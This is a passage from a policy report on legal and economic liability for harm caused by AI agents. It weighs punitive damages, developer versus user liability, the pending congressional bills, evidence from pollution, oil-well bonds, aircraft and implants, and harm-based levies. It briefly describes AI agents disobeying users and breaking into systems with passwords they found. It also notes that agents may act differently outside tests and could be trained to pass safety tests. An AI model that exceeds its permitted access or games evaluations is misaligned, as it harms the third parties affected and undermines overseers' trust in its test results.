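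American courts can award punitive damages, but usually only for malice or recklessness, so a merely careless developer would not pay them. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that such awards should rarely reach ten times the victim's loss, and $571 million is well below that level. A 2007 ruling is more of an obstacle because it bars juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, and a multiplier comes close to doing that.

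Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes a different use of punitive damages, to address uninsurable risks, meaning disasters so large that neither the developer nor any insurer could pay. Since suing after such a disaster would be pointless, Weil would make the developer pay earlier, when its system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse. He would not require proof of malice or recklessness.

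Suppose a disaster would do $100 billion of harm and the developer could pay only $5 billion. If 1,000 smaller incidents of the same kind happen for every disaster, a court following Weil's proposal would divide the uncovered $95 billion among them, adding $95 million to the damages in each. The developer would then face the full expected cost of the disaster while it still had the money to pay. Of the remedies a court could adopt on its own, Weil's proposal addresses the judgment-proof problem most directly.

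The size of the addition depends heavily on the figure of 1,000. If the true figure were 10,000, the right addition would be $9.5 million, and nobody has records of AI disasters from which to estimate the figure. Someone must also have a loss to sue over, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police did so little damage that it would probably never reach a court. If the smaller incident cost its victim $1 million, a $95 million addition would be far above the Supreme Court's usual limit on punitive damages, although the Court has made exceptions. In 1993 it upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm.

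### Developer, deployer or user

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, whom lawyers call the least-cost avoider. Suppose 10,000 shops use the same agent. Each shop could spend $500 a year on software that limits the agent to approved logins, or the developer could spend $1 million a year on training and testing it never to use a password it finds. The developer's option costs $100 per shop, so the developer should pay for break-ins. If only 1,000 shops used the agent, the developer's option would cost $1,000 per shop, and the shops should pay.

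The principle is harder to apply when the developer and the shop both need to be careful. If the developer pays for all the harm, the shop has little reason to think about which logins it hands over.

In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2005), Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier ask whether a manufacturer should pay when a customer uses its product and injures someone else. They conclude that customers alone should be liable if they can afford to pay for the harm they do. Those customers will use the product carefully and pay more for a safer one, so the manufacturer has a reason to make its product safer.

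Holding only users liable doesn't give developers enough reason to make agents safer when users have too little money to cover the harm. Suppose a user's agent has a 1% chance each year of doing $1 million of harm to an outsider, and the developer could cut that to 0.4% for $4,000 per user. The safer design is worth building because it prevents $6,000 of expected harm. A user with $1 million would pay up to $6,000 extra for it, but a user with $100,000 would pay only up to $600, because they can't lose more than $100,000. A developer that isn't liable therefore won't build it.

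Hay and Spier find that when customers are all alike, the best rule is to make the user pay as much as possible and the manufacturer pay the rest. The developer would then owe $900,000 after each accident. The safer design would save the developer $5,400 per user, so the developer would build it. The user would still lose $100,000, which gives them some reason to be careful.

The case for developer liability is weaker when some customers are more likely to cause accidents than others. Even with the safer design, the developer expects to pay $3,600 a year per user and adds that to everyone's price. A shop that would never cause an accident pays as much as a reckless one, and may decide not to buy. Hay and Spier show that leaving liability with users alone can then be better, even though some can't pay.

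A developer that runs an AI agent on its own servers can see how customers use it, and can charge risky customers more or cut them off. Most manufacturers cannot do this because they rarely see what customers do with their products. A developer that releases its model's weights gives up these options.

Suppose a thief tells an AI agent to break into a wholesaler's computers. The thief ought to pay for the harm, because the thief could have avoided it at no cost by not stealing. But the wholesaler may never find the thief, who may also have no money. The Institute for Law & AI told US senators that existing law will do too little to deter criminal misuse of AI. By Hay and Spier's reasoning, the developer should pay for any harm that the thief can't.

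A developer defends against misuse mainly by refusing requests and checking who its customers are. Both get in the way of honest users, as Hugging Face's staff found after the July attack. Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability therefore applies here: a developer that paid for every theft would refuse too much. Negligence, under which the developer pays only if it skipped reasonable checks, seems the better rule for misuse.

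The case is different when an agent disobeys its user. If the shopkeeper told the agent to read only public pages and it used a stray password, the shopkeeper could have done little else except choose another agent. The developer controls the training and can see when agents disobey. Making the developer strictly liable would do little to reduce the shopkeeper's care. The developer would also add its expected damages to the price, so shops that gain little from the agent would stop using it.

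Many cases will fall between these two. A shopkeeper who tells an agent to "get me that price list whatever it takes" hasn't asked for a break-in but has made one more likely, and could easily have worded the request better. In such cases, it makes sense for the shop to pay first and the developer to cover any shortfall.

### Liability or regulation

Liability applies only after someone has suffered harm, while a regulator can require precautions beforehand. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation.

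| Consideration | Which it favours | How it applies to AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk and how to reduce it | Liability, if firms know more than regulators | Developers know their own systems best |
| Whether firms could pay for the harm | Regulation, if they could not | Large developers could pay for break-ins like those of 2026, but many start-ups could not, and nobody could pay for a catastrophe |
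| Whether victims would sue | Regulation, if many would not | Many victims never learn whose agent harmed them |
| What the system costs to run | Usually liability, since courts act only when harm occurs | Courts are cheap while accidents are rare, though each technical case is expensive |

These considerations favour liability for a large break-in that the victim can trace to a rich developer, and regulation for catastrophes, harm spread thinly over many people and harm that nobody notices. Shavell thought society should often use both, since regulation can make poorer firms take some care while liability pushes richer firms to take more.

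Weil's main argument for liability is that a developer that has to pay for harm will use everything it knows about its own models to prevent it, while a regulator has to write its rules in advance. In a 2024 article, he argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, and impose strict liability. But he doesn't think existing law is enough, and in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (October 2026), he called for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

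The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model law that would apply strict liability only to developers of the most advanced AI models, and only when a model causes catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove a defect. The narrow scope would spare small firms and everyday products, but catastrophes are the accidents that developers are least able to pay for.

Maarten Herbosch sees less need for new rules, arguing in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that AI is mostly like other products. It poses special problems mainly when a system is very complex or when much of its benefit goes to people other than its owner. Herbosch also insists that the law consider how much control the victim had. A driver who chooses a self-driving car has more control than a hospital patient who doesn't know that AI is involved, and the wholesaler is much more like the patient.

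One change Herbosch suggests is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This matters a great deal to victims because a maker is liable for a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked bottle, however careful it was. For a design defect, American courts usually ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design, which is close to asking whether it was careless. Herbosch's change would therefore make developers strictly liable for one common cause of bad behaviour in agents, without requiring a new law. It is less clear how a court would distinguish inadequate data from good data that produced a flawed agent.

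Ramakrishnan puts more weight on regulation before harm occurs, because a bankrupt developer can't pay and a developer that fears lawsuits may avoid looking for problems. Shavell's second and third considerations support this view. The argument is strongest for catastrophes. It is weaker for ordinary break-ins, because regulators would have to know which precautions work inside laboratories that change their methods every few months.

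Others would give developers a safe harbour, meaning protection from lawsuits if they meet set conditions. Haykel describes one version, in which developers accept outside audits and publish safety information. A developer that can't be sued over what an audit finds has less reason to avoid the audit.

Whether a safe harbour increases care depends on how much care it requires. Suppose developers are strictly liable unless they spend $2 million on care. A developer with $30 million would otherwise spend nothing and expect to lose $3 million, so it spends the $2 million. A developer with $150 million would otherwise spend $5 million, but it cuts its spending to $2 million because that is enough to avoid liability. If the safe harbour requires $5 million instead, the richer developer keeps spending $5 million, and the poorer one still spends nothing because it expects to lose only $3 million.

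A safe harbour is a negligence rule whose standard a legislator or regulator sets in advance. Developers gain certainty and the public gains information, but nobody compensates people harmed by developers that qualify. If developers successfully lobby for a low standard, the richest of them will take less care than they would under strict liability.

Haykel also discusses compensation without fault, under which victims would receive money quickly without anyone having to prove who was to blame. This would help the wholesaler, but it would give developers a reason to take care only if careless ones paid more into the scheme.

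### Four proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward versions of most of these ideas, and none is law.

| Proposal | Status | Who would pay | For what | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Introduced in September 2025 | The developer, and sometimes the deployer | Physical, property, financial, reputational and emotional harm | Negligence, broken promises about the product, or strict liability for dangerous defects |
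| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Announced on October 1, 2026 | Developers and operators | Hacking | Lack of reasonable safeguards for developers; knowledge of the danger for operators |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Discussion draft of October 7, 2026 | Developers | Harm their agents do | Open to change while it is a draft |
| RISE Act (Lummis) | Introduced in June 2025 | The professional who used the AI, rather than the developer | Mistakes in professional work | Developers immune if they disclose enough, unless reckless or worse |

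The AI LEAD Act is the broadest proposal. According to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, it would classify AI systems as products, ending the doubt about whether product liability covers software. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* includes "financial or reputational injury" in its definition of harm. Covering these injuries would remove the largest gap in current law for victims of AI agents, and might also help people like the Matplotlib volunteer.

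Other provisions would make it easier to bring a case. A court could infer a defect from the kind of accident, without proof of exactly what was wrong with the system. Victims could recover reasonable legal fees, so a wholesaler that lost $50,000 could afford a case costing $200,000 if it expected to win. They would have four years to sue, starting when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. This would help victims who learn of a break-in only when the developer reads its logs.

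But the wholesaler might not be able to sue. The bill defines a claimant as any person, including a company, and its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer". Yet the section on who may bring a case lists only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general, and courts normally take "individual" to mean a human being. Unless Congress amends that section, Hugging Face could also be unable to sue, even though the bill covers its kind of loss.

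The bill's strict liability is also weaker than it sounds. The developer pays regardless of care only if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it. Victims would bear the losses from accidents without a defect, and might bear most of the harm from internal tests, since the developer hasn't sold anything. The Drug & Device Law Blog (2025) points out that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. The bill also counts the choice of training data as part of a system's design, which is the opposite of what Herbosch recommends. In a design case, the victim would normally have to prove that the developer had a reasonable alternative.

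The bill would make a deployer, such as a shop, liable only if it substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it, or if the developer was bankrupt or out of the court's reach. In the last two cases, the shop would pay in the developer's place and could try to recover the money afterwards. This reverses Hay and Spier's rule, under which the customer is liable first and the manufacturer is the backup. The reversal makes sense for agents that disobey, but it leaves a shop little reason to be careful about which passwords it gives the agent. State law could still provide that reason, since the bill overrides only state laws that conflict with it and lets states protect victims more strongly.

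The bill also bars developers from unreasonably limiting their own liability through contracts with deployers. A companion model law from the Future of Life Institute (2026) similarly voids contracts that shift an advanced developer's liability to other businesses, though it would divide liability among developers, distributors and deployers by how much each contributed to the harm. A contract between a developer and a shop can't bind the wholesaler, who never signed it, but it can move the cost to the shop, which has no say in how the developer trains the agent.

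If Congress passed the bill, victims could sue over harm that had already happened, according to Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. That would compensate some victims of the 2026 incidents, but it can't change how careful anyone was before them.

The AI Agent Accountability Act fits the known break-ins better. In a release carried by Targeted News Service, Hawley's office announced it as a way to hold operators and developers liable for hacking. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators have introduced it. The Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026) gives the fullest account in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it lacked reasonable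 safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause such damage.

This would address the need to prove intent, which blocks most claims under the hacking law today. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators in September that requiring proof of intent, a standard written for human hackers, could limit the use of such laws. He also urged them to adopt strict liability for AI developers, as reported in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Hugging Face and the wholesaler could both benefit, since they have losses that the hacking law covers.

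Developers of leading models could hardly deny knowing that their agents can hack, since they test for it. Most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which is a negligence test. Roll Call reports that Hawley spoke of "reckless" design when he first described his plans. In the running example, a court might find a developer reckless if it spent nothing on care but not if it spent $2 million, whereas a test of reasonable safeguards should require it to spend $5 million.

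Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, according to 葉. The threat of prison can deter the head of a start-up that couldn't pay for a fraction of the damage, but it may also make staff more reluctant to write down what they have noticed. The bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a false police tip or a hostile blog post.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (Trahan's release, Targeted News Service) is aimed most directly at protecting third parties. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for them to sue AI developers. How much care developers take as a result will depend on whether third parties can claim for purely financial losses and whether they must prove carelessness.

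Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use the developers' AI to serve clients, provided the developers publish enough about how it works and where it fails. The professionals would remain responsible for their own advice. NBC News reports that the bill excludes self-driving cars and gives no immunity for recklessness or wilful misconduct.

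That arrangement is reasonable where the professional can check the AI's work and has insurance, but less so for agents that act faster than anyone can check. The bill would probably not affect the wholesaler's claim, because a shopkeeper looking for chairs is not giving professional advice. A law firm's agent that broke into someone's files might be a harder case.

Any of these proposals that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, when its current term ends, will have to start again.

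## What liability changed in other industries

No AI developer has yet faced a law like the ones before Congress, but economists have studied how other companies behaved when their liability rose or fell. Companies that could harm strangers generally took less care when they expected not to have to pay for the harm. The evidence on harm to customers is less favourable to liability. For example, accidents became rarer after one American law took away some customers' right to sue.

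### DuPont's neighbours

From 1951 to 2013 DuPont made Teflon at a plant in West Virginia with a chemical it called C8, also known as PFOA. C8 doesn't break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood. It reached the neighbours' drinking water through the river, the air and DuPont's landfills. An independent panel of scientists later linked C8 to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. Most of the people harmed were strangers who had bought nothing from the plant and had never heard of C8. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) examines whether this pollution paid off for DuPont's shareholders.

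Lawsuits eventually forced DuPont to hand over thousands of internal documents, including a memo about a meeting in May 1984. DuPont had just found C8 in local tap water. Its executives could stop using C8, keep using it but incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. They carried on, and later more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales estimated what each choice was worth in 1984, treating money due in later years as worth less.

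| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profits from using C8 | About $1.1 billion |
| Cost of building and running the incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Cost of illness and death among 70,000 neighbours | $369 million |
| Fines and settlements DuPont eventually paid | About $100 million |

The health estimate is conservative because it includes only the six diseases and excludes environmental damage. If the incinerator had prevented all of this harm, it would have saved the neighbours about $20 for every dollar DuPont spent.

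DuPont paid about $1.1 billion in fines and settlements, but the largest payment, $670 million, came in 2017, 33 years after the 1984 meeting. At 1984 interest rates, DuPont could have covered that payment by setting aside about $31 million. The incinerator was therefore worthwhile for shareholders only if DuPont's managers thought they had at least a 19% chance of being caught. At 19%, DuPont would have expected to pay about 5% of the harm. In the running example, a developer that expected to pay that share would spend nothing on care.

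Shapira and Zingales doubt that DuPont's managers thought the chance of being caught was as high as 19%, because the company was caught through four unlikely events. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took a farmer's case because of a family connection. DuPont's staff had written candid emails without realising that a court could make the company hand them over. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people exposed to a toxic substance claim the cost of medical check-ups before they fell ill. The neighbours' lawyers used settlement money to pay for a health study of about 65,000 people. If each event had an independent 50% chance, the chance of all four happening was about 6%.

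That calculation probably understates the risk DuPont faced, because it covers only one way of getting caught. Another lawyer or scientist might have found the pollution. Some of the four events also increased the penalties rather than the chance of discovery.

Nobody knows what the managers believed. They may have underestimated the danger, since the 1984 memo recorded a consensus that C8 was harmless at low levels of exposure, although it omitted important evidence. DuPont was more cautious with its staff. It moved women out of the C8 unit after a study of rats suggested a risk of birth defects, and it set exposure limits for workers. The memo to executives reported that workers' exposure was below those limits, but it didn't mention a limit for the neighbours. This difference fits the view that companies neglect people who can't make them pay.

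DuPont also avoided learning more about C8's effects. When its scientists asked for money to study them in 1991, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Other companies had also been withholding reports of chemical risks. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered reduced penalties for late reports that year, it received 11,000, four times as many as in the previous 15 years.

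The main limitation is that this is a single case, chosen because it went badly wrong. It shows that a large, respected company can profit from harming strangers, but not how often this happens.

### Subsidiaries that can't pay

A larger study examines what happens when a parent company no longer has to pay for its subsidiary's pollution. The American law on toxic waste sites lets the EPA make a polluter pay to clean up its land. If a subsidiary went bankrupt, some federal appeals courts used to make its parent pay if the parent had been able to control it. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting site itself.

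Courts in some parts of the country already followed a similarly narrow rule, so *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) used those areas as a comparison group. Using EPA data on the plants of 6,953 parent companies, the paper compared plants in different areas that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. Where the ruling reduced parents' liability, plants put 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground over the next five years than plants elsewhere.

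The plants polluted more because they took less care. They made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution, while their output and employment barely changed. The increase came mainly from subsidiaries with weak finances. The theory of judgment-proof firms predicts this, because the parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay. Much of the increase also came from subsidiaries whose parents were short of money, perhaps because the parents needed the cash for more urgent bills.

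The people at risk were mostly strangers, such as a plant's neighbours and the taxpayers who fund clean-ups when nobody else can. But Akey and Appel measured pounds of waste rather than illness, and some waste is far more harmful per pound. Companies also report these figures themselves. The 5% to 9% increase is the effect of one change in one kind of liability, so removing all liability might have a much larger effect.

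### Texas oil wells

Texas changed the law in the opposite direction. An oil company is supposed to plug a well with cement when production ends, to keep oil and salty water out of the groundwater. Many small companies went bankrupt instead and left the job to the state. Fines had little effect on these companies. In 2001 and 2002 Texas failed to collect about two-thirds of the penalties it imposed on oil and gas companies, mostly because the companies had gone out of business.

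In 2001 the state passed a law requiring every operator to post a bond, which the state could use to pay for pollution or unplugged wells. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the law's effects. Operators had to comply when they renewed their annual licences, and the renewal month depended on when each had first applied. So during the first year, some operators had bonds while otherwise similar ones did not.

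Nearly all operators bought their bonds from an insurer. According to Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), which contains an earlier version of the study, a typical company paid 1% to 2.5% of the bond's value each year, while a risky one could pay 15% or more. A company with five wells could post a $25,000 bond, so it would pay $500 a year at 2% or $3,750 at 15%. That difference gave small companies a reason to improve their records or leave the business.

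Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* reports that the share of companies leaving the industry rose by 5 to 7 percentage points in the year the rule took effect. The share rose from 17% to 28% among the smallest fifth of companies and stayed at 7% among the largest fifth. Most of the production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

| Outcome | Change after the bond rule |
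|---|---|
| Wells abandoned by companies leaving the industry, per lease | Down 65% |
| Violations of water protection rules, per lease | Down 25% |
| Blowouts (sudden uncontrolled releases from a well), per drilling rig | Down 69%, or 51% when compared with Louisiana |

The rule worked partly by driving out careless companies. In the earlier version of the study, the companies that left had committed 42% more violations per well than those that stayed. But the companies that stayed also seem to have become more careful. Their violations per well fell by about 16%, compared with 19% for the whole industry, though these estimates are imprecise. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that violations by large drillers hardly changed. These drillers could already afford to pay for their accidents, so the bond gave them little new reason to take care.

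Unplugged wells and blowouts mostly harm third parties, such as taxpayers and people who drink the groundwater, although some affected landowners had leased their land to the driller. The evidence that the rule drove companies out is stronger than the evidence that it reduced pollution. Boomhower measured the effect on pollution mainly by comparing the years before and after the rule, so something else may have caused part of the improvement. The comparison with Louisiana makes this less likely for blowouts.

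The bonds were also too small. The Pulitzer Center (2021) reported that they covered only a sixth of Texas's clean-up costs in 2015. The head of the state's oil regulator said in The Texas Tribune's *Texas has thousands of abandoned oil and gas wells* (2025) that companies were abandoning wells faster than the state could plug them. Requiring bonds made small companies behave better, but the public still had to pay most of the clean-up costs.

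### Small aircraft

Some of the strongest evidence against broad liability comes from small private planes. American manufacturers delivered almost 18,000 of them in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994. They blamed lawsuits, many over planes they had sold decades earlier, although fuel prices and recessions had also reduced sales. In 1994 Congress barred most claims against the manufacturer once a plane was more than 18 years old.

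*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) compared accidents among planes above and below the age limit at which manufacturers' liability ended. Accidents became about 14% less common once liability ended. If liability had made flying safer, they should have become more common.

Helland and Tabarrok attribute the fall to the planes' owners and pilots, who flew less at night, filed more flight plans and retired more old planes. They argue that manufacturers' liability had created moral hazard among customers. The effect is surprisingly large, since a pilot can die in a crash whether or not the family can sue. One reason may be that injured passengers who could no longer sue the manufacturer were more likely to sue the owner.

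The study provides little evidence about whether liability leads manufacturers to design safer planes, because a plane's design doesn't change when it turns 18, and manufacturers were still liable for accidents during a new plane's first 18 years. AI developers, by contrast, can improve or withdraw an agent long after they start selling it. They would have less reason to do so if the law stopped holding them responsible for older agents.

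Most of the people who lost the right to sue had chosen to fly in a small plane, and many were piloting it. But the 1994 law doesn't apply to people who were not aboard, so someone hit by a falling plane can still sue its manufacturer, however old the plane is.

### Medical implants

Liability probably went too far in a case involving DuPont's Teflon. In the 1980s a small Texas company called Vitek made jaw implants that each contained about five cents' worth of Teflon. The implants broke down inside patients' jaws. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but reportedly spent more than $40 million defending itself. It then stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and so did other suppliers, some of them alarmed by lawsuits over silicone breast implants.

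In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. The suppliers' own patenting of new plastics did not change significantly, presumably because implants were a tiny part of their business.

This is also why the suppliers left so readily. Suppose a supplier earns $10,000 a year from implant makers and expects to spend $1 million a year on lawyers, even if it wins every case. It will stop selling to them, however much patients need the implants. The implant makers could pay a higher price or promise to cover the legal bills, but a small company's promise is worth little if the company is likely to be bankrupt when the bills arrive, as Vitek was.

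Patients were customers of the implant makers but had no dealings with suppliers such as DuPont. They could therefore do little to hurt DuPont's sales, but DuPont had a great deal to fear from their lawsuits. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from most such claims, unless they had also made or sold the implant or had supplied materials that didn't meet the agreed specification.

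A fall in patents doesn't necessarily mean patients were worse off, since some of the missing implants might have been as bad as Vitek's. The 36% figure may also be too high. If inventors moved from implants to other devices, implant patents would fall and patents in the comparison group would rise, so the study would count the same move twice.

A developer that sells access to its AI model is in a similar position to DuPont. If a furniture shop's agent harms a wholesaler and the shop goes bankrupt, the wholesaler will seek compensation from the developer. Under Hay and Spier's rule, the wholesaler would be entitled to it, because the user pays first and the maker covers the shortfall. The developer might then refuse to serve hospitals or other customers that bring in little revenue but carry a high risk of lawsuits.

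But AI developers differ from DuPont in ways that favour making them liable. DuPont sold a general-purpose plastic and didn't design the implant, whereas the model largely determines how an agent behaves, and its developer can make it safer. Selling access to models is also the main business of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are unlikely to abandon it because of lawsuits. Open-weight developers are more like DuPont, because they earn little from each use and can't charge risky customers more.

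### Research spending

Liability can also encourage innovation, since a company that pays for accidents has a reason to look for safer designs. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore tested this in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993). They compared manufacturers with different liability costs, using insurance records from the early 1980s.

Viscusi and Moore found that companies with low or moderate liability costs spent more on research as those costs rose. At the average level in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. At very high levels, however, higher liability costs went with less research. Liability affected research into products more than research into manufacturing processes, which makes sense because lawsuits over defective designs concern the product itself.

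This helps explain what happened with implants. The suppliers' legal costs were many times their sales to implant makers, so they had far more to gain from leaving the market than from developing a safer plastic.

The study compares different companies instead of following what happened when the law changed, which weakens its evidence. Companies that make complicated products may face more lawsuits and also do more research for reasons unrelated to those lawsuits. Most of the lawsuits probably came from customers and workers who used the products rather than from third parties. Research spending is also only a rough measure of safety.

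In the United States, AI developers probably pay for very little of the financial harm their agents do to third parties. If the pattern from other industries holds for them, making them pay for more of it should lead them to do more research into safer agents. The risk of discouraging useful work would be greater for an open-weight developer with almost no revenue.

### Is product liability worth its cost?

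In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that product liability often does too little good to justify its expense. Companies that sell dangerous products lose customers, and regulators set minimum standards, so the threat of lawsuits may add little. Polinsky and Shavell looked at small aircraft, cars and the whooping cough vaccine, and found little sign that liability had made any of them safer. Many victims already have insurance that covers part of their losses, and getting a dollar to a victim through the courts costs more than a dollar in legal expenses on average.

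In the running example, suppose full liability would lead the developer to spend $5 million on care, and legal expenses equal the damages paid. Society would then bear $5 million in care, $4 million in expected harm and $4 million in expected legal expenses, or $13 million in total.

| Share of the harm the developer bears without liability | Care without liability | Total cost without liability | Total cost with full liability |
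|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | $2m | $12m | $13m |
| 10% | $0 | $20m | $13m |

If lost sales already make the developer bear 35% of the harm, liability costs more than it saves. If the developer bears only 10%, liability saves society $7 million. A company is closer to the first case when its product endangers customers who can see the danger, and closer to the second when it endangers strangers, who can't take their business elsewhere. So the argument that market pressure makes lawsuits unnecessary is much weaker when strangers are harmed. The argument about regulation could apply to strangers too, but firms building AI agents don't yet face comparable safety standards in the United States.

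Legal expenses do matter when the victims are third parties. The wholesaler that lost $50,000 might need a lawsuit costing $200,000 to recover it, and society would be better off without that lawsuit unless the threat of it prevented a good deal of harm elsewhere.

In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied to Polinsky and Shavell that evidence from a few products was too limited to support such a broad conclusion. They also objected to judging tort law only by how many accidents it prevents and how cheaply it pays victims. In their view, anyone a company wrongfully injures is entitled to hold that company to account.

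Critics of Shavell and Polinsky have a strong point about the evidence. Liability has covered most products for decades, so researchers rarely see how companies behave without it. A study that finds no effect may have examined only a small change in liability. The DuPont case also suggests that markets and regulators sometimes depend on lawsuits for information. Neither could punish DuPont for what it knew about C8 until a farmer's lawsuit revealed the documents.

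The argument about accountability is harder to weigh against money. Under that argument, the wholesaler has a claim even if paying it would make no developer more careful. But someone who thinks the law should mainly reduce harm could reasonably prefer to spend the money for legal fees on prevention instead.

### What carries over to AI agents

The finding most likely to apply to AI developers is that companies take less care when they can't be made to pay for harm. It holds for both chemical plants and oil wells, though their technology and kinds of harm are quite different. It should also apply to start-ups that release powerful agents, and to large developers that put risky projects into small subsidiaries. OpenAI and Google are more like the large Texas drillers, at least for break-ins as costly as those of 2026, so a bond they could easily afford would probably change little.

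The long delay that protected DuPont is less of a problem with AI agents, because they usually do their damage within days. If DuPont had expected to pay for all of the $369 million in harm promptly, even a 6% chance of being caught would have justified the incinerator. But making the law stricter won't help outsiders who never notice a break-in.

Liability may not bring improvements as large for AI agents as it did for oil drilling in Texas. Drillers already knew that unplugged wells leak and that cement stops the leak, so they could act once they had a reason to. Insurers could tell from a company's record how risky it was. AI developers are still working out which precautions keep agents under control. Liability would give them a reason to find out, but the results would probably come more slowly and be harder to predict. Insurers would also have little history to base their prices on.

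Researchers would also struggle to measure the results. The EPA collects figures on toxic waste and Texas counts abandoned wells, but no one has a full count of the systems that agents have entered without permission. If a new law led victims and developers to look harder for break-ins, reports could rise even as break-ins fell. Independent tests of how often agents cross boundaries would avoid that problem, though agents may behave differently in ordinary use.

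A comparison group would also be difficult to find. Akey and Appel could compare plants under different courts because each plant is in one place. A developer usually sells the same model throughout the United States, so if California made developers liable and Texas did not, any extra care would protect people in both states.

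## Levies, compulsory insurance and bonds

A government could put a price on the risk before any accident, instead of waiting for victims to sue. It could collect a levy, or require developers to buy insurance or post a bond.

### A levy on expected harm

A Pigouvian levy is a charge equal to the expected harm an activity causes other people. The table compares it with a flat levy of $9 million in the running example, assuming accidents cost the developer nothing else.

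| Care | Levy equal to expected harm | Care plus that levy | Care plus a flat $9m levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0m | $20m | $20m | $9m |
| $2m | $10m | $12m | $11m |
| $5m | $4m | $9m | $14m |
| $8m | $2m | $10m | $17m |

The developer spends $5 million on care if the levy is based on expected harm, but nothing if the levy is flat, because care doesn't reduce a flat levy. A flat levy keeps the least valuable agents off the market, but a developer with an agent worth $12 million would still release it without precautions, and society would lose $8 million. Under the levy based on expected harm, the developer would release the same agent with $5 million of care, and society would gain $3 million.

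A levy works even if victims never learn whose agent harmed them, and even if the firm could never pay for an accident. A start-up with $30 million takes no care under strict liability, but it can afford $5 million of care and a $4 million levy. But the government keeps the levy, so victims get none of it unless the law sets some aside for them.

The levy should be lower if developers already pay for some of the harm. If lost sales and damages make the developer bear 35%, the levy should cover the other 65%, which is $2.6 million at the best level of care. A levy of the full $4 million would raise the developer's total cost from $9 million to $10.4 million. The developer would then hold back an agent worth $10 million, although society would gain $1 million from its release.

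The regulator doesn't have to estimate the harm exactly. In this example, any levy between half and one and a half times the expected harm leads the developer to spend $5 million on care. But the levy has to fall when the developer takes more care, so the regulator needs some way to see that care or its effects.

### What to charge for

A tax needs a base, which is the quantity the government taxes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) compares several bases for AI and warns that firms will adapt to whichever one a government picks. The table applies that warning to harm done by agents.

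| Base | How well it tracks harm to outsiders | How a developer could cut the charge but not the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Poorly, since precautions use computing too | Move training abroad, or build its own data centres if the levy covers only rented computing |
| Tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) | Roughly tracks use, but not care | Shift work to systems that the levy doesn't meter |
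| Revenue | Misses internal tests and free models | Sell the agent in a bundle and credit the income to other products |
| Number of agents | Tracks activity, but not care | Combine several agents into one |
| Test results | Well, if the tests resemble real work | Train the agent to pass the tests |
| Reported incidents | Well, but only for harm that someone notices | Stop looking for incidents |

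Computing power is easy to meter, but a levy on it could discourage care. OpenAI's new safeguards use an average of 20% more computing power in some parts of training, so the company would pay a higher levy for using them. A levy on tokens could also discourage care if it counts those used by software that reviews an agent's actions. If it covers only sales to customers, it misses internal tests.

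Test results come closest to measuring how much care a firm takes. Faivre and Cen discuss tax exemptions for systems that do well on safety benchmarks, but warn that a firm could satisfy the formal test without reducing the underlying risk much. A regulator could make this harder by keeping its test tasks secret and replacing them often.

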